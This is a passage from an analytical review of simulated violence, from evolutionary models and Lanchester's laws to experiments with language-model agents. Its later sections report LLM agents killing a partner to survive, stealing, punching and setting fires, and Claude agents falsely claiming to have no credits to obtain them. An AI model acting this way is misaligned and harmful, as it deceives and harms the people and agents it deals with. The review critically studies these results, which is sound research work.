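The abstract says that scarcity increases competition between groups, especially when resources are clustered, but these numbers only partly support that. Fewer wells led to more conflict, but removing wells both reduces the total supply of water and concentrates what is left, so the regression can't separate the effects of supply and clustering. Less rain was associated with slightly less conflict, but Seltzer considers this effect too small to matter. In his four more complex regressions, the effect of wells falls to about 17 conflicts, while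 that of rainfall grows to about 92. The effect of herds' water needs changes direction, from more conflict to less.

Changes in the climate over time also had little effect on conflict. This is weak evidence that predictability doesn't matter, because Seltzer's herders choose where to go based on the pasture and water they can currently see, without forecasting the weather. A herder that could plan might guard a reliable well more readily than an unreliable one.

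Crowding had by far the largest effect in the table. Seltzer observed that many small tribes could live together peacefully when land and water were plentiful, but even a few very large tribes fought often when they neared the limit of what the land could support. He did not divide the number of conflicts by the number of meetings between tribes, so part of this effect may come from herders meeting more often.

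### More food means more agents

In a simulation where agents breed, crowding and food supply are hard to separate. Bejjani and colleagues varied the supply of resources in experiments on foraging and extinction. When biomass initially covered half of the cells instead of one-sixteenth, the average peak population rose from 1,608 to 5,353. These experiments provide no direct evidence about violence, because agents could not attack.

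The number of agents at the start made much less difference. Populations that began with 128 to 8,192 agents reached a similar size within 50,000 steps, because resources limited how many agents the world could support. In this kind of world, a lasting increase in food leads to more agents, so any extra food per agent is mostly temporary. Once the population catches up, each agent may be no better fed than before.

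Population growth may explain why plentiful food brought peace in Gathering but more rain did not in Seltzer's model. The number of agents in Gathering is fixed, so more apples means more for each of them. Seltzer's herders can have children, who also need water. His regression compares worlds with equal populations, so it leaves out any fighting that rain causes by supporting more herders. The full effect of rain on the number of conflicts could therefore be larger than his coefficients.

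Researchers could separate these effects by varying the food supply while fixing the number of agents, then varying the number of agents while keeping the food per agent constant. They would need to count attacks per opportunity in both cases. None of the studies of evolving agents discussed here does all of this.

### Threat without a shortage

People may also fight because they expect others to take what they have, even if nothing is in short supply. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of expectation in 25 language-model agents. The agents were split into two groups with no shared history and lived in a virtual town for three simulated days. The researchers used Mistral models because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility.

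Throughout the simulation, the researchers added statements to what the agents perceived and remembered. In one condition, agents read that they felt the other group threatened their safety and resources (realistic threat). In another, they read that they felt it threatened their values and traditions (symbolic threat). A third condition combined the two, and in a fourth the statements denied both.

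Both kinds of threat made agents more hostile, but realistic threat had about twice the effect of symbolic threat. If the researchers coded each threat as 0 or 1, their coefficients imply that realistic threat alone raised the rate of hostile actions by about 39%, symbolic threat alone by about 17%, and both together by about 40%. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was present. Symbolic threat seemed to increase hostility by making agents favour their own group, while realistic threat also increased it directly.

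This is weaker evidence about scarcity than it may seem, because nobody in the town ran short of anything and realistic threat combined a danger to resources with a danger of physical harm. The comparison agents had read that they did not feel threatened, so the comparison may overstate the difference from agents who had read nothing about threat. The hostile actions were also often far from violent. In one published example, an agent arrives late, interrupts a discussion and shouts about the other group.

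Abdurahman and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the model by comparing its internal activity when it read threatening statements with its activity when it read the denials. They then added the difference to its activity while it responded to a meeting with the other group. This made its responses moderately more hostile, but the increase was larger for symbolic threat (0.78 standard deviations) than for realistic threat (0.55), the reverse of what happened in the town. These results suggest that threatening statements can cause hostility, but they don't explain why realistic threat mattered more there.

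Hostility also depended on how often agents met members of the other group, and on what terms. When the groups had more friendly contact in one hour, agents committed fewer hostile actions in the next, even though the statements about threat continued. The researchers did not control who had friendly contact, so calmer circumstances might explain both the contact and the drop in hostility. Total hostility fell sharply when the researchers separated the groups spatially, and when one group made up 80% of the town, most of the remaining hostility came from that group. Cutting the town's food supply without telling the agents how they felt about it would test scarcity more directly.

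## What do longer reach and deadlier weapons change?

The food supply affects what an attacker can gain, while the reach and damage of its weapon affect how likely it is to win and what it risks. A deadlier weapon can reduce fighting if both sides run the same risk, as in the Hawk-Dove game, or increase it if only the victim suffers, as with the beam in Gathering.

### Lanchester's laws

Reach also affects how many members of a group can attack at once. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of combat that show why this number matters. Let m and n be the numbers of fighters left on the two sides, and suppose all are equally skilled and kill at a rate a.

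In the first model, which gives the linear law, fighters meet one to one along a line, and anyone without an opponent waits. If l fighters on each side are in action, each side loses fighters at the rate a × l. The losses are equal, so when 10 fight 7 until one side is gone, 3 are left.

In the second model, everyone can attack at once, and several fighters can pick the same target. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies it faces:

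dm/dt = −a × n and dn/dt = −a × m

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that m² − n² stays constant during the fight. With 10 against 7, it is 100 − 49 = 51, so the larger side has √51, or about 7, fighters left when the smaller side is gone. The larger side's lead grows as the fight goes on. When the smaller side is down to 3, the larger still has almost 8. Under this square law, a group's strength is its members' skill multiplied by the square of their number.

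Surprise also matters more under the square law. Suppose two groups of 10 meet, and one ambushes the other, killing 3 of its members before it can fight back. The rest of the fight is 10 against 7, so the ambushers finish with about 7 survivors under the square law but only 3 under the linear law.

In *Fight the power*, Johnson and MacKay (2015) applied these laws to human evolution. They calculated a fighter's chance of dying when its side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by k to 1 and fights until the enemy is wiped out. The chance is 1/k under the linear law and 1 − √(1 − 1/k²) under the square law. At 3 to 1, a fighter has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law and about a 1 in 18 chance under the square law.

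This reduces the collective-action problem of war. In the earlier example of a group of 26, each fighter expected to lose 1 unit through injury or death and to gain only 0.08 units from its share of the land. If the risk falls to a sixth of its earlier level, the expected loss is about 0.17 units. That is still twice the fighter's own share, but it is close to what the fighter and its relatives gain together if group members are as closely related as in Choi and Bowles's model. Choi and Bowles's simulation leaves this effect out, since every fighter has the same 14% chance of dying however uneven the sides are.

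Johnson and MacKay suggest that most deadly fights in human evolution were raids in which many attackers ganged up on a few victims. If so, people may have evolved to judge a group's strength by the square of its size. The laws show why such an instinct would have been useful, but they aren't evidence that people have it.

A long reach makes ganging up easier, but it isn't necessary, since chimpanzees gang up with their hands and teeth. Nor is it always enough. In a battle in Wyoming in 1867, about a thousand Sioux warriors with bows attacked fewer than a hundred defenders through a narrow ravine. The enemy was within range, but most of the warriors could not shoot because the men in front blocked their aim. Unaimed fire also brings the result closer to the linear law, because a larger group has more people who can be hit by chance.

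Johnson and MacKay report that the outcomes of modern battles usually come closer to the linear law than to the square law, partly because an outnumbered army can find ways to stop the enemy from using its full strength. They expect the square law to fit better in small raids, where the victims have less chance to do this.

### Making attacks weaker

In the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues, sighted agents evolved to attack rarely but accurately. An attack normally does 10 points of damage and kills every agent it hits. The researchers also tested attacks that did 5 or 2.5 points, using four seeds for each strength in a world of 256 by 256 cells. Attacks of every strength covered the same three-by-three square.

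With attack damage halved, agents attacked much less often and made far fewer kills per attack. The population grew, and agents spent more of their time moving and eating. Halving the damage again had only a small further effect.

Bejjani and colleagues explain that selection favours a weaker attack less because it is less useful. The drop in the attack rate supports this, since the rules still let agents attack as often as before. The researchers also suggest that agents with weak attacks became less skilful at attacking, but kills per attack would have fallen even if their skill had not changed. A healthy agent survives one hit at half strength, so killing it takes at least two. Sighted agents on this map made 0.76 kills per attack at full strength, and with the same aim they would make roughly 0.38 at half strength and 0.19 at quarter strength.

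Weakening attacks probably also made them riskier for the attacker. A full-strength hit kills the victim before it can respond, but a victim hit at half strength may run away or strike back. This could explain why the first halving mattered so much more than the second, since the first had already removed the safety of an instant kill. The attack rate also started at only about 1.4% of steps, which left little room for a second large drop.

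### Three kinds of attack in Neural MMO

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, gave their agents a choice of weapons. Neural MMO is a reinforcement-learning environment modelled on online role-playing games in which many players share a world. Agents earn 1 point for every time step they stay alive and nothing for fighting. They start with 10 points of health, 32 units of food and 32 of water, and they use up one unit of each per step. The attacks are as follows:

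| Attack | Reach | Damage | Hits needed to kill a healthy agent | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 1 cell | 10 | 1 | None |
| Ranged | Up to 2 cells | 2 | 5 | None |
| Mage | Up to 3 cells | 1 | 10 | Target can't move for two steps |

Every point of damage also transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A melee kill therefore yields 10 units of each, which keeps the killer alive for another ten steps. A patch of forest gives only 5 units of food and then takes time to grow back. Suarez and colleagues included this transfer as an incentive to fight. The reward for harm is more direct than in the world of Bejjani and colleagues, where a killer still has to collect what its victim leaves behind.

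At each step in Neural MMO, an agent chooses one movement and one attack. It can choose not to move, but the published list of attacks has no option for not attacking. An agent that wants to avoid a fight has to stay out of reach or choose an attack with too little range to hit anyone. The simulation can therefore show which weapons agents prefer and what distance they keep, but it is a poor measure of how willing they are to fight.

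Suarez and colleagues report that the agents learned to fight. They used the melee attack effectively, moved sideways during fights, and attacked when a target came to the edge of their reach. The researchers deliberately made melee too powerful, so that whoever struck first would win, and agents learned to keep their distance. The evidence for this is mostly maps of where agents attacked and how they valued the positions of others. In the main experiments, the program chose each agent's target, always the agent with the lowest health. When different populations shared a world with combat switched on, those trained with combat easily outlasted those trained only to forage. This shows that what they had learned was useful, but it doesn't measure how often they attacked.

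Suarez and colleagues describe other uses of the weapons only as intentions. They meant the ranged attack to allow longer, less risky fights, and the mage attack to let an agent either escape or hold a victim in place while moving closer to kill it. The hold lasts two steps, just long enough to walk from three cells away to one, so the second tactic could work. But they give no figures on how often agents used the mage attack in either way.

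Reach and damage change together in Neural MMO, so the effect of reach can't be separated from that of damage. None of the studies covered here varies reach while keeping damage fixed. Bejjani and colleagues varied how far agents could see and how hard they could hit, but not their reach. Researchers who test reach separately will have to account for the extra targets it gives each agent. On a grid, a reach of one cell in every direction covers 8 neighbouring cells, and a reach of three covers 48. With 6 agents per 100 cells, an agent has about 0.5 possible victims at a reach of one and 2.9 at a reach of three. The number of attacks could therefore rise sixfold even if agents took the same share of their opportunities to attack.

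### Did spears lead to more war or less?

Anthropologists disagree about what happened when human ancestors acquired weapons that kill at a distance. Wrangham (2004), in *Killer species*, argues that killing members of other groups benefits the attackers when resources are contested and they can kill at little risk to themselves. Every death weakens a rival group, which makes it easier to win territory later. Most animals compete for resources without killing their neighbours, so Wrangham thinks low risk to the attackers distinguishes the species that do kill.

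Chimpanzees usually keep this risk low by attacking in numbers. Several males hold a lone victim by its hands and feet while others injure it, and the attackers are unlikely to get even a scratch. When chimpanzees hear a single stranger calling, they advance only if their party has at least three males. Bonobos and most monkeys don't kill in this way. They live in more stable groups, so their neighbours rarely find one alone. According to Wrangham, humans can also keep the risk low by striking the first lethal blow, for example by throwing a spear. He notes that raiders in the Andaman Islands attacked by surprise and withdrew if they met serious resistance or lost a man.

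Kelly (2005), in *The evolution of lethal intergroup violence*, drew the opposite conclusion about spears, which he thought made attacks riskier for the attackers. A blog post, *Paleolithic Peace Through Strength* (2005), quotes National Geographic's summary of his view, that the invention of the spear about a million years ago began 985,000 years of relative peace. This is plausible because chimpanzees have to get close enough to hold their victim, while a person with a spear may wound an attacker first.

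The same weapon can deter open attacks and encourage ambushes. Suppose a successful attack is worth 4 units, and an attacker whom the victim notices in time loses 10 units from injury. If the attacker achieves surprise with probability s, its expected gain is 4s − 10(1 − s), which is positive when s is above 71%. If the victim gets a weapon that does twice as much harm, s must be above 83%. An attacker that succeeds 75% of the time would then no longer attack, but one that succeeds 90% of the time still would. If the attacker has a spear too, its chance of killing before the victim can respond may also rise, say from 75% to 90%, which would make attacking worthwhile again.

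Wrangham and Kelly disagree about who gets to strike first and whether the victim can hit back. Lanchester's laws can't settle this because they leave out surprise. Under these laws, if both sides get equally deadly weapons, a increases for both and the fight ends sooner, but the number of survivors stays the same. Wrangham and Kelly may agree more than they seem to, because Wrangham expects little violence between groups with balanced power.

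The evidence from the past doesn't settle how weapons affect rates of killing either. Wrangham estimates that killings by other groups caused about 140 deaths per 100,000 chimpanzees a year, or 356 if suspected cases are included. War caused about 165 deaths a year per 100,000 hunter-gatherers and 595 per 100,000 people in small farming societies. The rates for chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers are similar even though only hunter-gatherers have weapons, which doesn't suggest that weapons have a large effect in either direction. But the two differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't isolate the effect of weapons.

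Kelly's long peace also depends on people having thrown spears very early. Milks, Parker and Pope (2019) point out in *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears* that many researchers think the earliest weapons were held in the hand rather than thrown, and some think only our own species used projectiles. The oldest complete hunting weapons are wooden spears from about 400,000 years ago, and it is unclear whether people threw them or stabbed with them.

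An unpublished simulation seems to support the view that weapons make killing more common. *The Coevolution of Weapons and Aggression* (Feldman, 1995) describes a master's project at Johns Hopkins University by Philip Feldman, not the Feldman who worked with Lehmann. The simulated organisms graze on a grid, and their genes determine whether they attack no one, everyone, only relatives or only non-relatives. Without weapons, an attack succeeds if the attacker has invested more of its food in "teeth" than the victim has in "armor". A successful attacker takes half of the victim's energy reserves.

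Feldman ran this world nine times without weapons, for a million steps each. In most runs, organisms that attacked no one took over, typically making up more than 90% of the population after the early generations. In a few, organisms that attacked non-relatives dominated for a long time. Feldman then repeated all nine runs with the same seeds but switched on weapons halfway through. Organisms that attacked non-relatives came to dominate every run, and populations became smaller and less diverse. Because each pair of runs was identical until the weapons were switched on, the weapons almost certainly caused the change.

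Besides increasing damage, however, Feldman's weapon makes armour useless, can be carried without penalty, and guarantees that an armed organism that strikes first will kill its victim. An armed victim can defeat an unarmed attacker, but it never gets to hit back at an armed one. An armed attacker therefore runs no risk as long as it strikes first. These rules build in Wrangham's low-risk killing and prevent the deterrence that Kelly described. The simulation shows that perfect first strikes favour aggression, but we can learn little from it about weapons that sometimes miss.

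Feldman's model also defines "non-relative" unusually broadly, as any organism with a different genome, so a parent may attack its own child if the child has a single mutation. This probably explains much of the loss of diversity. Genes in the model can also change an organism's attack radius, which could have provided evidence about reach, but Feldman reports no results for it. He acknowledges that he simplified the model on purpose and that nobody can truly validate simulations of this kind.

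Weapons might also change how people behave within their own group. Phillips, Li and Kendall (2014), in *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, suggested that weapons made cheating more dangerous, because even a weak person with a spear can kill a strong one. They tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which 40 players used strategies from a set of 25, and those that scored well left more copies of themselves. In the version with weapons, a player entered a dispute whenever defections by itself and its opponents added up to 200. Each player in a dispute had a 5% chance of being eliminated.

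Over 100 generations, cooperative strategies lasted an average of 5.6 generations longer with weapons than without, while uncooperative ones lasted 8.8 generations less. The strategy of always cooperating gained the most, lasting 48 generations instead of 24. The way the model counts defections may explain this. Two players who keep defecting against each other reach 200 defections in 100 moves, but if one of them never retaliates, it takes 200 moves. A player that tolerates exploitation therefore scores fewer points but gets into fewer deadly disputes.

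This result depends on the assumption that disputes follow automatically from defections, with no player deciding to use a weapon. A defector who could kill a cooperator to rob it might do much better. The model also has only one group at a time, so it can't show whether weapons make war more or less likely. Members of a population could in principle cooperate more with each other while becoming more dangerous to neighbouring groups, as in models of parochial altruism.

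*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* raises a timing problem with the idea that better weapons caused humans to evolve stronger loyalty to the group. It dates this change to about 300,000 years ago or shortly afterwards, so a new and more effective kind of weapon should have appeared at about that time. But people already had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old.

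## Do language-model agents attack each other?

In the simulations described so far, attacks became common because they helped agents reproduce or earn more reward. A language-model agent was not evolved or trained in the simulation where it acts. Its model stays the same throughout a run, so it can adapt only through the text it receives, such as a list of recent events or its own notes.

A language-model agent gets its habits from training that takes place before the simulation. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, in which people share, bargain, threaten and take revenge. They then usually give it safety training, which encourages helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. When a prompt offers an attack action, these influences can conflict, and the balance differs between models, so the same simulated world can be violent with one model and peaceful with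 another.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether models act to survive when nobody tells them to. They put agents on a 30 by 30 grid similar to Sugarscape. They told the agents which actions were possible and that an agent dies when its energy runs out, but gave them no goal.

| Action or event | Effect |
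|---|---|
| Move one cell | Uses 2 units of energy |
| Stay in place | Uses 1 unit |
| Send a message | Uses 1 unit |
| Reproduce | Uses 150 units |
| Step onto an energy source | Gives 50 units |
| Share | Gives a chosen amount to an agent in view |
| Attack | Kills an agent in view and takes its energy |

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. If both stayed where they were, they would live for 20 steps. If one killed the other at once, it would have 40 units and live about twice as long before starving. Sharing only moved energy from one agent to the other. The agents were not told in the prompt that no energy sources would appear, and in many trials they searched together until both died.

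Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from 2024 or 2025. They then repeated it with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game" prompt) | Shared ("game" prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
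| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some agents gave their victims a reason for attacking. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another said its neighbour had attacked it first. The prompt describes attacks as fatal, so either some attacks failed or the model was wrong about what had happened.

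The percentages are less precise than they look. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their averages and standard deviations fit six for each model and prompt. On that count, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The zeros are uncertain too, because a model that attacks in 30% of such situations has a 12% chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

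The abstract reports attack rates of over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released later, never attacked, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4. The results therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that larger models are more aggressive.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop in attacks under the "game" prompt as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the extra sentence in that prompt changed neither the energy costs nor the chance of survival. If the drop is real, it mainly shows that the model responds to how the prompt describes its situation. Their discussion also reverses the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their own figures show attacking only under the ordinary prompt.

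Another of their experiments gives a better reason to doubt that a single survival instinct explains the attacks. They told an agent to fetch a treasure, and in one version the only route crossed deadly poison. If the same instinct explained both experiments, the models that killed for energy should also have refused to enter the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it completed the task in only a third of the trials. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, entered the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, yet it completed the task only a third of the time.

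The two-agent test also fails one of the conditions for emergent violence, because the agents had no peaceful way to feed themselves. In Masumori and Ikegami's larger simulation, which had up to 60 agents and ran for 1,000 steps, energy sources grew back, so agents could eat without attacking. GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, mostly when they shared little. GPT-4.1 mini agents tried to reproduce and shared little. Some models therefore attack even when they can find food, but Masumori and Ikegami don't report how often agents had the chance to attack.

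### Attacking without seeing the target's strength

Moroni and colleagues counted the opportunities to attack. Their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which never attacked in the two-agent test. In their 135 runs, each starting with 50 agents, it attacked, but rarely. When at least one other agent was in view, an agent usually moved on to look for sugar.

The attack rate depends on what counts as an opportunity to attack. Agents attacked in about 7.6% of the decisions they made with another agent next to them, but on only 1.2% of the 376,000 opportunities the researchers counted. The researchers counted every neighbour at every step, apparently even when an agent was already travelling and the program did not prompt the model for a decision. The 1.2% therefore probably understates how readily the model attacked when it had a choice.

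Attacking was risky because the agent with less sugar almost always died and neither agent could see how much the other had. The researchers calculated when an agent that knew both amounts should attack. Its expected gain is the chance of winning times the target's sugar, minus the chance of losing times its own sugar. Suppose an agent has 30 units, its neighbour has 12, and the best free cell in view holds 3. Attacking would gain it about 12 units on average, so it is better than foraging. If the agent has 12 units and its neighbour has 30, attacking would lose it about 12 units on average.

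Agents attacked on 1.41% of the opportunities where this calculation favoured an attack and on 1.03% of the others. They attacked most often, on about 2.6% of opportunities, when they had over 100 units more than the neighbour. The rate was 0.8% when they had slightly less than the neighbour and 1.5% when they had over 100 units less. The attacker won 58.5% of the fights, and about four attackers in ten died.

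Moroni and colleagues call this "emergent combat rationality" and suggest that agents somehow estimate their neighbours' strength, perhaps from the results of earlier fights. A simpler possibility is that agents, which can see their own sugar, attack more readily when they have a lot of it. Most of their victims would then be poorer than they are, even if they chose them at random. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether agents with the same amount of sugar attack poorer neighbours more often than richer ones. The same comparison would test their suggestion that much poorer agents attack out of desperation, since an agent with 100 units less than its neighbour may still have plenty.

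The prompt's hint about kinship had almost no effect. The inherited numbers ranged from −1 to 1, and an agent's number differed from those of adjacent agents by an average of 0.645 when it attacked and 0.606 when it did something else. The correlation was 0.024, so this difference explained about 0.06% of the variation in attacks.

Agents attacked neighbours whose number was close to −1 on about 2% of opportunities, compared with 1.35% for those whose number was close to +1. Nobody intended this effect, and Moroni and colleagues suspect that it arose because GPT-4o mini associates negative numbers with threat. A researcher who had given one tribe negative numbers and another positive ones might have mistaken this difference for hostility between tribes.

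The ravens in Turchin and Burtsev's simulation spared their kin because agents that robbed strangers left more offspring than agents that robbed relatives. A habit of sparing relatives can't spread this way among the language-model agents, however useful it would be, because every newborn runs on the same model.

### Does hunger make them more aggressive?

In the simulation by Moroni and colleagues, attacks made up about 4–5% of decisions when sugar was scarce and 2–3% when it was plentiful. This fits the common claim that scarcity causes violence, but the effect is small. Because the figures are shares of all decisions, they may partly reflect how often agents stood next to each other.

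*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, suggests the opposite. Twenty agents, all running on a version of DeepSeek-R1, start on a 50 by 50 grid with 50 units of energy each and live for at most 100 steps. They can't strike each other, but an agent can take energy from a neighbour, which dies if it has none left. Agents can also leave written notes, which the researchers call artifacts, for others to read, change or destroy.

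The language model never changes, but each of these agents has personality traits, including one for dominance, which its offspring inherit with random changes. If agents inclined to dominate survive better, that trait could spread. In this respect the simulation is between an evolving population and a group of identical language-model agents.

Aggression was rare under all conditions, but groups were most aggressive where food was plentiful. Agents there fought over territory, punished each other and took each other's energy to show dominance. One announced that it had taken 20 units from another agent and would continue "to assert dominance in the area".

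The agents with plentiful food also had a longer record of the past, 20 steps instead of one, which might have helped them keep up quarrels. But another group with the same long record and scarce food was less aggressive, so memory alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that hunger makes cooperation more valuable, while well-fed agents can spare the effort to defend an area. Economic defendability makes this puzzling, because the plentiful food was spread evenly over the map, so an agent would gain little by guarding one part of it.

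More frequent contact could also explain the result. Agents with plentiful food interacted with a larger share of the population than agents in the main experiment did, and they may have lived longer, which would give each more time to get into fights. The researchers adjusted their counts for the number of agents but not for the number of meetings.

TerraLingua's counts of aggression come from Claude models that read the logs and labelled what happened. Such labels can be unreliable. A Gemini model that another team used to find violations in a different simulation counted failed attempts, and even agents' later memories of a theft, as separate violations. TerraLingua had its models check their labels against the logs, which should reduce such errors. It counted about 9 cases of aggression per 100 agents when food was plentiful, and 12 when food was scarce and agents couldn't read the notes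 others had left.

The researchers attribute the low level of aggression to safety training, which makes models cooperative by default. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, also found that agents rarely sabotaged each other. Their agents ran on five small models and used energy for every word they generated, so even thinking brought them closer to shutting down. They earned energy by answering exam questions. In half of the experiments, the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy.

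Safety training is one possible explanation for this restraint. Another is that sabotage may have brought too little benefit. Agents split the reward when they solved the same question, so removing a rival could in principle help, but five agents had 12 questions to choose from each day and could easily pick different ones. The researchers did notice that competing agents sometimes gave each other self-serving advice.

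### Five towns with the same laws

The largest differences between models appeared in a much more elaborate world. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town built for the company Emergence AI, with more than 40 places to visit, real weather and news, and over 120 tools for agents to use. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, each with a name, a profession, a diary, long-term memories and a list of its relationships with the others.

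An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies only if its energy runs out or the town votes to remove it. To recharge, it needs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also steal up to 10 credits from a neighbour, though the victim will know who did it. Other tools let agents punch each other or set fire to a building, which then burns for four hours. Under these rules, a punch can't kill, but a theft can leave the victim unable to recharge.

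The prompt and the descriptions of these tools label assault, theft and arson as crimes. However, the prompt also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "Influence", one of an agent's four needs. Agents can also restore it peacefully, by writing a good blog post or hugging someone. But because a punch itself satisfies a need, the assaults don't fully meet the definition of emergent violence. The thefts fit it better, since a thief gains only credits, which it could also earn by winning a grant.

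Akkil and colleagues ran five towns with the same setting, professions and rules. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

| Model | Own town: violations per 100 actions | Own town: agents alive at the end | Mixed town: violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
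| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 10 | 4.2 |

Grok's agents all died within four days, so the number of crimes per action is a fairer comparison than the total. By that measure, they were nearly as violent as Gemini's agents, which kept breaking the law for the full 15 days.

In these runs, violence was neither necessary nor sufficient for a town to collapse. Thefts may well have contributed to the collapse of Grok's town, but Gemini's agents were at least as violent and all survived. GPT-5 mini's agents committed few crimes, yet all died. They never cast a vote and hardly coordinated, which suggests that failing to manage energy and credits can be as deadly as violence.

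Claude's town had no violence, but some agents lied to get credits, and a count of assaults, thefts and fires would miss this. Agents asked others for a credit, saying they had none and were about to shut down. The credit records showed that 18 of these appeals were false, more than in any other town. An agent that repeated the same lie to five neighbours added five to this total, so there were fewer than 18 separate schemes.

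The ranking of the models is less certain than the table makes it look. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, without saying how many, and published figures for one run they considered representative. They report that each town's general character was the same in every run but that the numbers varied. The ten agents in a town also react to one another, so their punches are not independent pieces of evidence about a model. The researchers warn against ranking models on this basis. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and the Grok version did no reasoning before it acted.

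### Retaliation

In Grok's town, the fighting began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, who punched back in the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Anchor responded with a threat, demanding double the money back. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and similar chains of punches, threats and thefts continued for the rest of the run.

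Blackbox was an intelligence specialist with instructions to take what it could and trade in secrets. Anchor's title was "Conflict Mediator", but its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The same instructions led to no assaults in Claude's town, so they can't explain the difference between the models, though they may explain which of Grok's agents fought first.

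Retaliation can then continue without benefiting anyone. The victim remembers the attack and may describe its relationship with the attacker differently, and it reads both the memory and the description before deciding what to do next. In human writing, people who are hit often hit back, so a model trained on that writing may do the same. Agents in Gathering, by contrast, learned to shoot over millions of steps because removing a rival left them more apples. Anchor recovered nothing by punching back, although it may have regained some Influence.

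Some quarrels ended quickly. In *TerraLingua*, one agent repeatedly took energy from a neighbour, which then took some back and called this self-defence. The thief wrote a public record of the thefts and walked away to avoid further conflict. The victim warned that it would respond to any hostile move, but the published messages show no further theft between the two. Leaving was easy on TerraLingua's large, open grid, whereas agents in Emergence World had to return to the same few places to vote, do research or win grants, so they kept meeting the agents they had fought with.

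### What happens when different models live together?

Grok's agents were far more peaceful in the mixed town than in their own, committing 0.4 violations per 100 actions instead of 4.6. Claude's agents committed a few crimes in the mixed town, after committing none among themselves. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of those around it. They conclude that testing a model on its own can't show how it will behave among others.

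The evidence about Claude concerns one agent, Kade, which committed three violations in the mixed town. On the tenth day, Kade threatened a Gemini agent called Flora (each town had its own Flora) and then stole from it twice. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade targeted only Flora, so this looks more like revenge than the adoption of local norms.

Kade may not have behaved differently in the two towns. It committed 3 violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in Claude's town. At the same rate, we would expect about 1.3 violations in Claude's town, with a 26% chance of none. The provocation probably did differ, since nobody in Claude's town burned down Kade's home.

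The behavior of Grok's agents changed much more, but their roles also differed between the two towns. In the Grok-only town, they filled all ten roles, including Anchor, whose instructions called for conflict, and Flora, whose instructions suggested using resources to "destabilize rivals". In the mixed town, Grok's agents had only three roles, and Gemini's agents had both Anchor and Flora. Part of the drop could therefore come from the change in roles rather than from living among peaceful agents.

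An agent's role and its model both seem to affect how often it commits violations. The agent in Kade's role committed 3.6 violations per 100 actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07 when it ran on Claude. But agents on the same model also differed widely: Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while Anchor, also on Gemini, committed 3. Researchers could separate the two effects by running many mixed towns and giving the models different roles each time.

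Akkil and colleagues say the count of 237 covers assaults, thefts and arson, but it appears to include threats too, because one of Kade's three violations was a threat. They also give conflicting figures for the fires Flora set, 28 in one passage and 56 in another.

### Coalitions and threats

Violence in these worlds is mostly between individuals. Agents in TerraLingua formed coalitions, but in the published examples they did so to explore, find food and share energy rather than to attack others. The agents also divided up work and kept notes that members of their own group read far more often than outsiders did. A group like this has the communication and shared memory that the evolved starlings lacked, so it could in principle organise a raid.

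The closest published example is a written dispute. Late in one run, agents wrote notes ordering every agent to report to a "command hub" and threatening those who refused. Agents replied with declarations of independence and calls for free collaboration. A later order threatened agents who collaborated without permission with "destruction". The notes don't show whether anyone carried out these threats, so the dispute doesn't meet Glowacki's definition of war. It lasted 187 steps, and no agent lives longer than 100, so the agents who wrote the first orders had died before the last one appeared. Later agents could continue the dispute because they could still read the notes.

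## What keeps simulated societies peaceful?

In Grok's town in Emergence World, victims hit back and the fighting continued until the agents died. But expecting retaliation could also lead agents to leave each other alone. In another simulation, the threat of a fight made agents cooperate.

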